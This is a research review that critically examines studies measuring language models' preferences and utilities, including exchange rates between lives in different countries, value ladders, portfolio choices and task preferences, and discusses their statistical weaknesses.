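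The first possible source is the text a model is trained on in pre-training. Writing about saving lives in poor countries often comes from charities and global health agencies, which present it as urgent and good. A model could pick up that tone and rate a rescue in Pakistan above one in the United States without having learned to value the people differently. Mazeika and colleagues favour this explanation. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) also suspect it in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, because the models they studied came from developers in three countries and all changed their answers with the setting.

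Preference training could also produce unintended values. In this later stage of training, people or other models rate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the highly rated ones. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Randomness, Not Representation* that this tends to optimize for the raters' approval. If raters reward visible concern for disadvantaged groups, a model may learn to favour those groups even when doing so would save fewer lives.

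The wording of the question may also create a value that appears nowhere else. Trhlik and colleagues re-examined an earlier audit of GPT-4o mini in which the model compared places on traits such as how beautiful their people are. It favoured rich Western places, whereas the United States ranked below China and Pakistan in the lives experiment. A person could think both that Switzerland is prettier and that aid to Nigeria is more urgent. But a researcher who ran only one of these experiments and treated the result as the model's attitude to poor countries would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they ran.

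### Asking in other ways

The original question is open to misreading because it asks which piece of news the model prefers, rather than which people should survive. News that ten people in Nigeria survived an illness may also suggest that good medical care is reaching people who used to go without it, so even someone who values every life equally could prefer it to the same news from a rich country. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this by adding that the people saved would otherwise die, and the sizes of the utilities changed little. Stating in each option that the other group dies would remove the ambiguity.

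Khan and colleagues tested the effect of giving a model no way to answer "equal". They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle and on a four-point scale with no middle option. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. On the four-point scale, it again favoured some countries over others. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers largely result from how the researcher asks the question.

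Mazeika and colleagues reasonably reply that if GPT-4o were indifferent between countries, its forced answers should average out to 50–50 and no ranking should appear. A ranking did appear on the four-point scale, so the forced answers carry some information that the neutral answers leave out. "No preference" may be the polite reply that GPT-4o learned to give when asked to compare human lives, and Mazeika and colleagues say a direct question would produce this kind of denial. But most people who ask a chatbot such a question would let it decline to choose, so the neutral answer may better predict what they will see.

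A more informative test would keep the "No preference" option and vary the number of lives. A model that values all lives equally should choose whichever option saves more people, whereas a model that avoids the topic would stay neutral even at 10 lives against 1,000. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so they tested whether the ranking of countries appears but not the 10-to-1 rate.

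Trhlik and colleagues ran the broadest re-test, on five models that include Claude Sonnet 4.6. They reduced the outcomes to 50 and asked about all 1,225 pairs, twenty times each, in five settings. In one setting they asked the question directly, and in the other four the model had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering, whereas in the original study they replied with one letter.

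The overall ranking barely changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but rankings within single topics were less stable. For outcomes about human lives in seven world regions, the lowest correlation between two settings was 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.42 for a Qwen3 model. Claude's ranking did change when human lives were compared with an AI outcome. When it was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions, but it did so for none of them when asked the question without any added context.

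Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 between settings for the median pair of outcomes, and by 1.89 for rates between money and human life. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divide one outcome's utility by the other's, whereas *Utility Engineering* derives its rates from logarithmic utility curves. If saving a life has a utility of 3 in one region and 2 in another, their rate is 1.5, while a logarithmic curve with a slope of 0.5 gives a rate of e^2, or 7.4. If a new setting lowers the 2 to 1.5, their rate rises by a third, to 2, while the logarithmic rate nearly triples, to 20. A shift of 2.47 in their measure could therefore mean a much larger shift in the rates from *Utility Engineering*.

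Some of the 2.47-fold shift is probably noise. It compares the largest of five rates with the smallest, and five fits to the same setting would also differ a little. Dividing by utilities close to zero amplifies these differences, which may be why a tenth of the pairs shifted by a factor of 22 or more. Comparing the settings two at a time gives a typical shift of 1.55-fold. But the setting does have an effect of its own. In a separate experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B compared countries, changing the setting altered the answers significantly in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature.

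Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed stable when long software logs came before the question. These results are compatible, because a software log has nothing to do with the choice, whereas a school essay or a Reddit post gives the model a reason to answer in a certain style. A high correlation between two sets of utilities also doesn't guarantee similar exchange rates. The sets can correlate at 0.96 while individual gaps between utilities differ by half a point, and at a slope of 0.25, half a point changes the exchange rate by a factor of about 7.

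The setting still had an effect when the models had time to reason, and Trhlik and colleagues saw the same general patterns when the models answered with one letter. This leaves unclear whether reasoning brings the rate between two countries closer to 1 to 1, because the setting could double a rate from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20.

Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share of significant changes in rank between settings (33%), and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, had the lowest (12%). But the average outcome moved about as many places for Claude (2.6) as for Llama (2.7), so the gap in shares isn't good evidence that more capable models are less stable. Claude's answers were probably less noisy, which makes a change of the same size easier to detect.

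Wording affects other measures of values to very different degrees. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that it shifted answers by 69 to 100 percentage points when four OpenAI models, including the reasoning model o3, answered four versions of trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), answers to a questionnaire about values varied by 9.3% across five wordings, while decisions in everyday scenarios varied by only 2.5%. The five wordings were rewrites of one prompt for clarity, so they were probably a milder change than a new setting would be.

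There seems to be no solid replication of the GPT-4o exchange rates. An article in the online magazine Pirate Wires (2025) reran the experiment on models from October 2025, with race, sex and immigration status as new categories. Those changes mean it cannot confirm the old rates, and because it uses the same method, its results are just as sensitive to the slope. Khan and colleagues recovered a ranking of countries from GPT-4o but no rates, and Trhlik and colleagues used other models and another definition. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-4o favours some countries' people when it has to choose between them and cannot call them equal, but it gives little support to any particular exchange rate.

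### Retraining a model's preferences

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether they could change a model's utilities directly, using the views of a simulated citizen assembly as the target. In a real assembly, a random sample of citizens meets to discuss a question. To simulate one, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question as six different Americans, with ages, jobs, incomes and other details drawn from US census data and a randomly assigned party, Democrat or Republican. The share of the six who chose each option became the target. If four of the six preferred a carbon tax to a tax cut, for example, the retrained model should choose the carbon tax two-thirds of the time.

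They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by continuing its training on 10,196 of these questions. They added a second term to the training objective that kept the model's internal activations close to their original values, to preserve its general language ability. On 2,550 questions held back from training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its political position also moved away from the cluster of other models, which the team considers a sign that the change generalizes.

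The held-back questions were new pairs, but they used the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, and each outcome appears in about 55 training questions on average. A model that learned where the assembly ranks each outcome would do well on the new pairs without learning anything about unseen outcomes. The starting figure of 73.2% also shows that many of the pairs were easy. The simulated citizens never discussed the questions with each other, so the target is closer to a small opinion poll simulated by one language model than to the result of a deliberation.

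Retraining had a weaker effect outside the two-option format. Llama 3.1 8B named its highest-utility option in 36.6% of the open questions before retraining and in 30.0% afterwards. The team considers this tendency mostly preserved, but the new utilities did not predict the retrained model's answer in 70% of the open questions.

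## Tests in which one option is better by construction

Mazeika and colleagues could only check a model's answers against its other answers, because nobody can say whether a model ought to prefer a horse to a kayak. If researchers write the options so that one is better, as a sound kayak is better than a leaking one, they know in advance which answers a coherent model should give. Two studies from 2026 did this, one with statements about the world and the other with investment portfolios.

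### Seven versions of one statement

If a model prefers a used car to a holiday, it should also prefer a better car to the same holiday. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this reasoning to test the claim that coherence grows with scale. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and produced a "value ladder" for each, made up of seven versions from least to most desirable, with the original wording as step 4. For a statement about a recession, step 1 would describe the deepest slump and step 7 the mildest.

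Many outcomes don't allow this. The abolition of the Electoral College either happens or doesn't, and it is unclear whether a 20% rise in the number of Hindus in the world is better or worse than a smaller rise. The team also left out outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as sums of money, because they wanted to vary quality. The 510 outcomes yielded 146 ladders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 picked the property to vary and wrote the other six versions. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for faults such as two properties changing at once, and the team rewrote them.

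GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, then audited the ladders with three checks:

- It chose between every two steps of a ladder, in both orders. The team dropped a ladder if fewer than 95% of these 42 choices matched the intended order, and 123 ladders survived.
- It judged, ten times for each pair of neighbouring steps, whether the higher step was a legitimate improvement in the chosen property. The team dropped a ladder if at least four of its six pairs were clearly suspect, and 124 survived.
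- It sorted the seven versions from a shuffled list. One misplaced version was enough to remove a ladder, and 109 survived.

The 100 ladders that survived all three checks went into the experiment.

### From win rates to a score

The team compared each version on a ladder with 30 fixed statements from the 2025 collection. They asked about every pairing 20 times, ten times in each order, or about 420,000 questions per model. The win rate is the share of the 20 answers in which the model chose the ladder's version. Each combination of a ladder and a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for 3,000 curves per model.

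Strict monotonicity is the share of these curves on which the win rate never falls from one step to the next. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate it with two invented curves:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The lower curve fails because the model chooses step 5 slightly less often than step 4, although step 5 is better.

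A large dip makes the preferences circular. If a model picks step 4 over a statement X, X over step 5, and step 5 over step 4, a dealer could trade it around the circle like the stamp collector. A smaller dip, such as a fall in the win rate against X from 0.90 to 0.80, need not create a circle among the model's majority choices, because it still usually prefers both steps to X. Strict monotonicity is therefore a stricter requirement than transitivity.

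It also compounds small errors, because a dip at any of the six steps fails the whole curve. If each step independently had about an 8% chance of a dip, 60% of curves would pass. An agent that chose its answer to each prompt with one coin flip, then repeated that answer every time, would pass about 3% of curves.

### What the ladders showed

The study covers ten models. Six of them ran both with and without reasoning, a mode in which the model works through the question in writing before it answers. The table also gives the share of curves with a rising trend, meaning that a statistical test found the model chose the ladder's version more often at higher steps.

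| Model | Strict monotonicity, no reasoning | Strict monotonicity, reasoning | Rising trend, no reasoning | Rising trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
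| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% | – | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – | 81.5% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – | 83.6% | – |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | – | 87.4% | – |

Strict monotonicity averages 59.5% across the 16 combinations of model and mode. Ajayi and colleagues, who expected a coherent agent to score near 100%, conclude that earlier work overstated these models' coherence.

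They also tested whether the step number helps predict the model's choices. For each ladder, they fitted a formula to 80% of the pairs, predicting the answer from the step number and the comparison statement, and tested it on the other 20%. They measured how often the formula rated a random answer in which the model chose the ladder's version above a random answer in which it didn't. This averaged 91.8%. It fell to 66.4% when they shuffled the step numbers, which left only the comparison statements to predict from. After a correction for multiple tests, the step number improved prediction in 95.1% of cases.

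This result is useful for forecasting a model's choices, but the test was fairly easy. On average, the fitting data included between five and six of the seven steps against any comparison statement, so the test mostly involved filling gaps in curves already fitted to nearby points.

GLM-4.5 base, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, has the widest gap between the two measures. The step number helped predict its choices on 99% of ladders, but only 10.1% of its curves were monotone. An appendix attributes the low score to a strong trend in the wrong direction. That is hard to reconcile with the trend test, which looks only for rising trends and found one in 87.4% of the same curves. The scoring method is a more likely cause. The team read the model's probabilities directly instead of collecting answers, so its win rates could probably take any value, and tiny dips would count as failures.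 If so, its score isn't comparable with those of the other models.

### Are the dips small?

Ajayi and colleagues addressed the objection that a curve can fail because of one trivial dip. They fitted the best monotone curve to each set of seven win rates, and these curves explained 93% of the variation on average. They accept that the models mostly move in the right direction but say that a coherent agent must also get the whole order right.

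They also argue that the models themselves rank the steps in the ladder's order. When a model chose between two steps of the same ladder, it picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. A model that fails against the comparison statements is therefore contradicting its own choices, whether or not other people agree with the ladder's order.

Whether confusion about the order could explain the dips depends on the model. Only six of the 21 pairs on a ladder are neighbours, and a model is most likely to confuse those. Models got 97.3% of the direct choices right, so if all their mistakes involved neighbours, they would misorder about 9% of neighbouring pairs. That is close to the 8% chance of a dip per step worked out above, so confusion could account for the dips on average. It can't for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. That model got 99.0% of the direct choices right, so it misordered at most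 3.5% of neighbouring pairs, but its score of 41.3% implies a dip at about 14% of steps.

The invented curves are also a poor guide to what the dips look like, because the team ran all the trials at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer. Ten repetitions of a question are then close to ten copies of one answer, so most win rates will be near 0, 0.5 or 1. At temperature 1, a perfectly coherent model would sometimes show a dip because 20 answers are a small sample, but that can't explain a dip at temperature 0.

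But win rates at temperature 0 don't show how strongly a model leans. Suppose its chance of choosing the ladder's version against X is 51% at step 4 and 49% at step 5. At temperature 0 the win rate falls from 1 to 0, just as it would if the chances had been 99% and 1%. Ajayi and colleagues describe the models as committing decisively to each choice because win rates were near 0 or 1, but temperature 0 produces such win rates even when a model is nearly indifferent. Repeating the test at temperature 1, with more trials, would show whether the dips are reversals or small fluctuations around indifference.

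Chawla and colleagues found inconsistencies that one ranking plus equal noise for every option could not explain, which is some evidence that not all such dips are noise. But they used other models and items, so their result doesn't settle what caused the dips on the ladders.

### Flat curves pass

A flat curve counts as monotone, so an agent that always picks the first option would score 100% on strict monotonicity without reading the options. Its win rate would be 0.5 at every step, because the team showed each pair in both orders. An agent that could not rank the ladder's topic against the comparison at all, like the person comparing the pyramids with the giant panda, might do equally well. On direct choices between steps, however, the first agent would be right only half the time.

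Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the flattest curves. Averaged over the ladders, its win rate hardly changed from step 1 to step 7, and it had the lowest share of curves with a rising trend. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves were monotone but only 58.0% showed a rising trend, so at least 22% of all its curves counted as monotone without a detectable rise. For GLM-4.5 hybrid without reasoning, which scored almost as high, the minimum was 0.4%.

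A flat curve can reflect a sensible preference. If a model values a cure for a disease above any improvement in its personal finances, every step of a finance ladder will have a win rate of 0 against the cure. But this test is easy to pass, like the pairs of very different outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, so a flat curve is little evidence of whether the model would keep the steps in order against an option closer to them in value.

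Flat curves can only have raised the average of 59.5%, so they don't undermine the general claim of incoherence. They do weaken comparisons between models, since a model may score highest because it is consistent or because the comparison statement determines most of its choices. Scores restricted to the curves on which a model's answer changed would help separate these explanations, but Ajayi and colleagues don't report them.

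### Who decided which version is better

The ladders may favour the models that wrote and checked them. Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and then came first in the test. GPT-5.5 removed every ladder that it could not sort exactly as Opus 4.6 had, so the two models agree on all the ladders that remain.

The second check was also lenient. Only 9 of the 146 ladders had six clearly legitimate steps. Another 115 were inconclusive, but the team kept them because they wanted strong evidence before dropping a ladder. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders therefore contain a step that the audit did not confirm. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart, in which case a dip is a fault of the ladder. They suggest a study comparing human and model judgments of the steps.

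Results by topic need similar caution. Without reasoning, average strict monotonicity ranged from 38% on personal freedom to 68% on life and species, with religion at 40%. With reasoning, it ranged from 39% to 89%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which are sharper about religion than about endangered species. They argue that general imprecision can't be the cause, because it would affect all topics equally.

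There are too few ladders to support that conclusion. Religion has one ladder, personal freedom has three, and life and species has four, while US politics has 29. Small groups can produce extreme averages by chance, and one badly written ladder could account for the whole result on religion. GPT-5.4's improvement on religion from 7% to 10% with reasoning is about one curve out of 30. Topics may also differ in how many flat curves they produce. For example, if most models rank the survival of species above nearly all the comparison statements, those ladders will pass easily.

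### Size within the GPT-5.4 family

OpenAI sells GPT-5.4 in three versions, nano, mini and standard, and comparing them avoids some of the differences between companies. Mini had the highest strict monotonicity both with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, nano scored 25.3%, mini 54.1% and standard 41.3%. With reasoning, they scored 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Two small models from other companies, Llama 3.1 8B (60.0%) and Ministral 3B (58.2%), did about as well without reasoning as the standard GPT-5.4 did with it.

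OpenAI does not publish the models' parameter counts. The same questions cost the team $4.79 on nano, $18.83 on mini and $61.70 on the standard model without reasoning, so the models probably increase in size in that order. But price doesn't measure size directly, and three models provide limited evidence of a trend.

Ajayi and colleagues point out that companies often make small models by distillation, training them to imitate a larger model's outputs. A small model may then inherit the results of training that only the larger one received, so its parameter count would be a poor guide to where its preferences came from. They conjecture that distillation makes a model more coherent, which would explain why mini beats standard. They did not test this, and nano's results may count against it. If nano is also distilled, it should share the benefit, yet it scores lowest without reasoning.

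In the same study, the larger models in this family did pick the better of two steps of a ladder more often in direct choices. Without reasoning, nano picked the better step 95.8% of the time, mini 98.4% and standard 99.0%. With reasoning, they did so 98.5%, 99.2% and 99.4% of the time. The number of ladders on which the model made no mistakes rose from 24 for nano to 56 for mini and 70 for standard without reasoning, and from 64 to 79 to 85 with it. Outside the family, Ministral 3B made no mistakes on 12 ladders and Llama 3.1 8B made none on 34.

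Some of this rise may reflect the audit, since GPT-5.5 selected ladders that suit its own judgment and the GPT-5.4 models are closely related to it. Recognizing the better of two versions of a statement also depends partly on reading ability, which is a strength of larger models. Still, whether a trend appears depends on the measure. Larger models in this family agree more often on which version is better, but they are not reliably steadier when each version is compared with an unrelated statement.

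### What reasoning changes

Reasoning produced the largest gains in the experiment, adding 32.9 percentage points for nano, 20.2 for mini and 17.3 for the standard GPT-5.4. Nano with reasoning scored higher than the standard model without it, and Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. Because the gains were smallest on the topics with the lowest scores, they also infer that reasoning helps a model apply an order it already has but doesn't create one.

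The effect was much weaker outside OpenAI's models. Opus 4.6 gained 4.1 points and Nemotron 3 Super gained 2.1, but GLM-4.5 hybrid fell 8.8 points, from 79.5% to 70.7%. These three models showed no gain on average, so the study is mainly evidence about the GPT-5.4 family.

Even those gains may be partly overstated, because the table shows that the share of curves with a rising trend fell in all six models when they reasoned. A model that reasons may settle on a general rule, such as always putting a public benefit ahead of a private one, and then answer the same way at every step. Its curves would be flatter, which makes them more likely to pass. That could explain some of the improvement in strict monotonicity, although the formula's predictions also improved with reasoning in all three GPT-5.4 models, by 8.9 points for nano and 2 to 3 points for the others.

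The team capped the output of the GPT-5.4 models at 150 or 200 tokens in the reasoning runs, while most other reasoning models could use 3,000. A model that runs out of tokens before it answers gives no usable response, and the team excluded unreadable responses from the win rates without reporting how many there were. If the missing answers came mostly from difficult pairs, the scores with reasoning would look better than they should.

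### Portfolios that dominate one another

Two numbers describe each portfolio, which makes it easier to define a better option. Economists had used a related method on an earlier model, GPT-3.5, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). The model divided budgets in tasks on risk, time, social preferences and food. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), it averaged above 0.997 on a consistency index, higher than people in comparable experiments.

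Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two annual portfolios and reply with A or B. The prompt gives each portfolio's expected return (the average gain) and standard deviation (how widely the gain varies). In one example, one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. They built the questions from 170 portfolios, with returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%.

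One portfolio dominates another when it has a higher expected return and a lower risk. For example, a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 15% dominates one with 7% and 25%. Buchanan and Foster point out that a person who enjoys risk could prefer the dominated portfolio without contradiction. The test therefore assumes that the model prefers higher returns and lower risk, which their estimates supported for all twelve models.

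Most pairs involve a trade-off, and then coherent agents can disagree. Buchanan and Foster describe each model by a utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation, and β the model's aversion to risk. Take a portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another with 12% and 35%. With β at 0.003, near the lowest estimate in the study, the utilities are about 6.6 and 7.9, so the model takes the riskier one. With β at 0.011, near the highest, they are about 2.9 and −3.1, and it takes the safer one. Both models could rank all 170 portfolios without a single circle.

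The monotonicity index is the share of dominated pairs in which the model gives the better portfolio the higher probability. It involves no third option, so it is closer to the direct choices between steps of a ladder than to strict monotonicity.

For the transitivity index, Buchanan and Foster ask a model to compare each pair of three portfolios in a separate prompt. If the first two answers form a chain, such as a over b and b over c, the model should then choose a over c. The index is the share of such chains that hold. Sets whose first two answers form no chain don't count, so random choices would score 0.5.

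### Removing position and temperature

Buchanan and Foster also ask each question with the portfolios swapped, but instead of averaging the win rates, as Mazeika and colleagues do, they take half the difference between the log-odds in the two orders. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Consider again the model that prefers x to y by 1 but has a bias of 4 towards the letter A, which makes it look nearly indifferent after averaging. Its log-odds are 4 + 1 = 5 when x comes first and 4 − 1 = 3 when y does. Half the difference is 1, the model's actual preference for x.

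Temperature divides every score before the model turns scores into probabilities. For two labels with scores u(a) and u(b) and temperature τ, the odds of a against b are

P(a) / P(b) = e^((u(a) − u(b)) / τ)

If a's score is 2 higher than b's, the model chooses a over b 88% of the time at temperature 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. The percentage stays above 50% at every temperature because a positive score difference divided by a positive temperature is still positive. Temperature alone therefore cannot change which option a model ranks higher within a prompt, or create or remove a circle in the underlying order. But at a higher temperature, a model's individual answers contradict that order more often, so a trader dealing with it would see more circles than the index measures.

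Buchanan and Foster could read the scores of the seven open-weight models directly. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, they had to estimate the order from repeated answers, 25 per question in the transitivity test. These estimates can be wrong for close pairs, since an option with a true 55% chance of being chosen will get fewer than half of 25 answers about 31% of the time.

### Whether the indices move with size

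The monotonicity index was 1.000 for all twelve models, so it can't be used to detect an effect of size. The dominated pairs were easy. On a set of them that Buchanan and Foster also used to measure position bias, the log-odds between the two portfolios averaged 6.1, or odds of about 450 to 1.

The transitivity index varies a little. Buchanan and Foster tested the open-weight models with three wordings, and the table shows the index for each.

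| Model | Parameters | Main wording | Compact wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 8 billion | 0.994 | 0.893 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.957 | 0.940 | 0.901 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.986 | 0.951 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 0.983 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.992 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.983 |

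With the main wording, scores show no clear relation to size. Averaged over the three wordings, the four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters score 0.952 and the three larger ones 0.982, suggesting a possible rise with size, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama has a higher average than any of the larger models. Comparisons within families are also mixed. Qwen3 14B scores higher than Qwen3 8B in every wording, whereas the larger Llama scores lower than the smaller one in the compact wording. These gaps reflect few cases, because the test contains at most 180 sets of three portfolios. In the main wording, the two Qwen3 models differ by about five sets or fewer.

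Among the commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 1.000 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.987. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, the lowest in the study, although Buchanan and Foster's summary gives the lowest score as 0.957. With 25 answers per question, sampling error may explain part of Haiku's result. The commercial models' sizes are unknown, and most of them are already at the ceiling.

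Larger models weren't consistently less influenced by position either. Buchanan and Foster counted how often an open-weight model picked the same letter when the options were shown in both orders, which means position decided the answer. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons with a dominating portfolio, but it happened in 14% of trade-offs and in 42% of pairs with about equal utility for the model. On those near-equal pairs, the rate was higher for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (59%) than for the 8-billion one (38%), but lower for Qwen3 14B (39%) than for Qwen3 8B (53%).

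One of Buchanan and Foster's tests comes close to a ladder. They moved in small steps between a portfolio the model liked less than a reference portfolio and one it liked more, asking at each step whether the model preferred the result to the reference. Every model passed with a score of 1.000. But to pass, a model's preference only had to switch sides somewhere along the way, so a dip before or after the switch would not lower its score. Scoring the same answers for strict monotonicity would show whether the dips that Ajayi and colleagues found with statements also appear with numbers.

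### Reasoning and training in the portfolio test

Buchanan and Foster had four of the small open-weight models explain their reasoning before choosing. The bias towards the first option grew in three of them, and Qwen3 8B switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. In Llama 3.1 8B the bias grew about fifteenfold, from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds, while the response to differences in utility between the portfolios grew about fivefold. These results don't directly contradict the gains on the ladders, because Ajayi and colleagues average over both orders of the options.

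They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen utility function. One version was meant to be nearly indifferent to risk (β = 0.0001) and the other more cautious (β = 0.0045). On portfolio questions not used in training, the versions' choices gave estimates of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Given two identical portfolios, both versions split their probability almost evenly, and more evenly than the original model did. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore become more consistent in several ways without growing, at least on portfolio questions. Part of the training objective, though, penalized the same failures that the tests measure. The cautious version also became less transitive. Its transitivity index fell from 0.994 to 0.958, with five of its 120 chains ending in a circle.

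## Choices between tasks that the model then has to perform

A model faces no consequence for picking the worse portfolio. Wang and colleagues attached a consequence to choosing by showing a model two tasks, asking which one it preferred, and telling it to do that task in the same reply. They tested twenty models from ten developers and concluded that preferences become stronger and more coherent as capability increases, as Mazeika and colleagues had reported for stated preferences.

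### Three experiments

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Three of the tasks were tedious (converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, writing numbers as Roman numerals, sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). The longer version always had twice as many items, ranging from 5 versus 10 to 80 versus 160 for most tasks. Each model made 900 choices.

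Another experiment used 180 real questions of the kind people post on the question-and-answer site Quora, 20 in each of nine categories such as factual lookup and relationship advice. The team added 20 "leisure" questions. To create these, they let the models write on any topic, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent a casual question that could have prompted each text. For example, an essay on fungi became a question about what makes fungi so special.

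The remaining experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic work tasks, with 20 tasks from each of nine economic sectors. Models compared 900 pairs of questions from different categories and 720 pairs of work tasks from different sectors. Each model received each pair once, in random order, at temperature 1.

The team fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an extra term, α, for a constant bias towards the first option. They report the scores and α on the Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

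### Whether these choices are revealed preferences

Wang and colleagues argue that their design is incentive-compatible, meaning that the model has a reason to answer truthfully because it must perform the task it picks. Economists use the term for experiments in which, for example, a participant choosing between a mug and a pen takes home whichever she picks. Otherwise, she might only give the polite answer.

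*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models state with their decisions in concrete scenarios, and called those decisions revealed preferences. For example, a model might say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then decide what to do as the controller of a trolley. In a later study, Wang and colleagues reject the label "revealed preferences" for such decisions because the trolley is still hypothetical.

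Wang and colleagues' own design meets the definition of a revealed preference because the model acts on its choice, but it is less clear that having to act changes the choice. The mug works as an incentive because the participant keeps it and cares which object she gets. A model writes the letter of its choice on the first line of its answer, and the prompt differs from an ordinary forced choice mainly in the instruction to do the task afterwards. If that instruction doesn't affect the letter, the experiment has measured only a stated preference. Asking the same questions without requiring the work would test this, but they did not run that control.

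The model has the least at stake when it chooses between occupational tasks. The team cut replies off after 300 tokens to save money, and they reasonably point out that the model has no information about the cutoff when it chooses. But according to the prompt, some tasks come with reference files that the model would get later, which implies that it could not finish those tasks in its reply.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) describes a closer test. Anthropic showed the model pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and asked it to choose the one it preferred and complete it. Anthropic then repeated the test with other wordings, including a casual one that did not ask the model to do the task. The task scores under different wordings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89, except when the wording asked which task would be most helpful. That ranking correlated at only 0.48 with the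 ranking of preferred tasks.

The ranking therefore stays fairly similar when the model doesn't have to perform the task it chooses, which suggests that having to do the work has little influence on the choice. But the 3,600 tasks include requests to help with harassment and sabotage, which Claude models consistently rank at the bottom. They would probably rank those tasks there under any wording, and this raises the correlations.

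Eleos AI Research, which assessed the model independently for the same card, looked at harmless tasks separately and found that the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted which tasks it chose. Its stated preferences tended to favor creative and complex tasks, but it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. If this is true of other models, their choices between everyday tasks provide information that their stated preferences lack, and the design of Wang and colleagues is worth the extra effort.

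The Eleos result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview's choices favoured difficult tasks more strongly than those of any earlier Claude model tested. Eleos tested two intermediate snapshots of the model, which may explain some of the difference.

### Cycles and strength across the twenty models

Wang and colleagues measure coherence by the cycle probability, using every set of three options that a model compared with each other (2,400 sets per model for the questions and 1,680 for the occupational tasks). They measure preference strength by how far the fitted chances of winning are from 50%, after removing position bias.

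The table gives correlations with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index unless otherwise noted. The figures in brackets are rank correlations, which use only the order of the models and so give less weight to extreme cases.

| Measure | Questions | Occupational tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle probability (logarithm), all models | −0.67 (−0.65) | −0.41 to −0.63 with six other yardsticks |
| Cycle probability, without strongly position-biased models | −0.60 (−0.43), 14 models | −0.25 (−0.22), 13 models |
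| Preference strength, all models | 0.51 (0.52) | 0.55 (0.60) |

A cycle trend appears for the occupational tasks. Wang and colleagues plot it in an appendix and report it against six other measures, including a coding index and the models' release dates. Their main text gives a figure for these tasks only after removing the models with strong position bias. Across the remaining 13 models, the correlation is −0.25, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.42). The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the result does not rule out a trend. For the questions, the correlation stays significant after the removal, but the rank correlation does not (p = 0.13).

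The team removed models whose α was 200 points or more in either direction, meaning they pick the same position at least 76% of the time when two options are equally good. Some models are far above that cutoff, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which has an α of 964 on the occupational tasks, or odds of 257 to 1 in favour of whichever task comes first.

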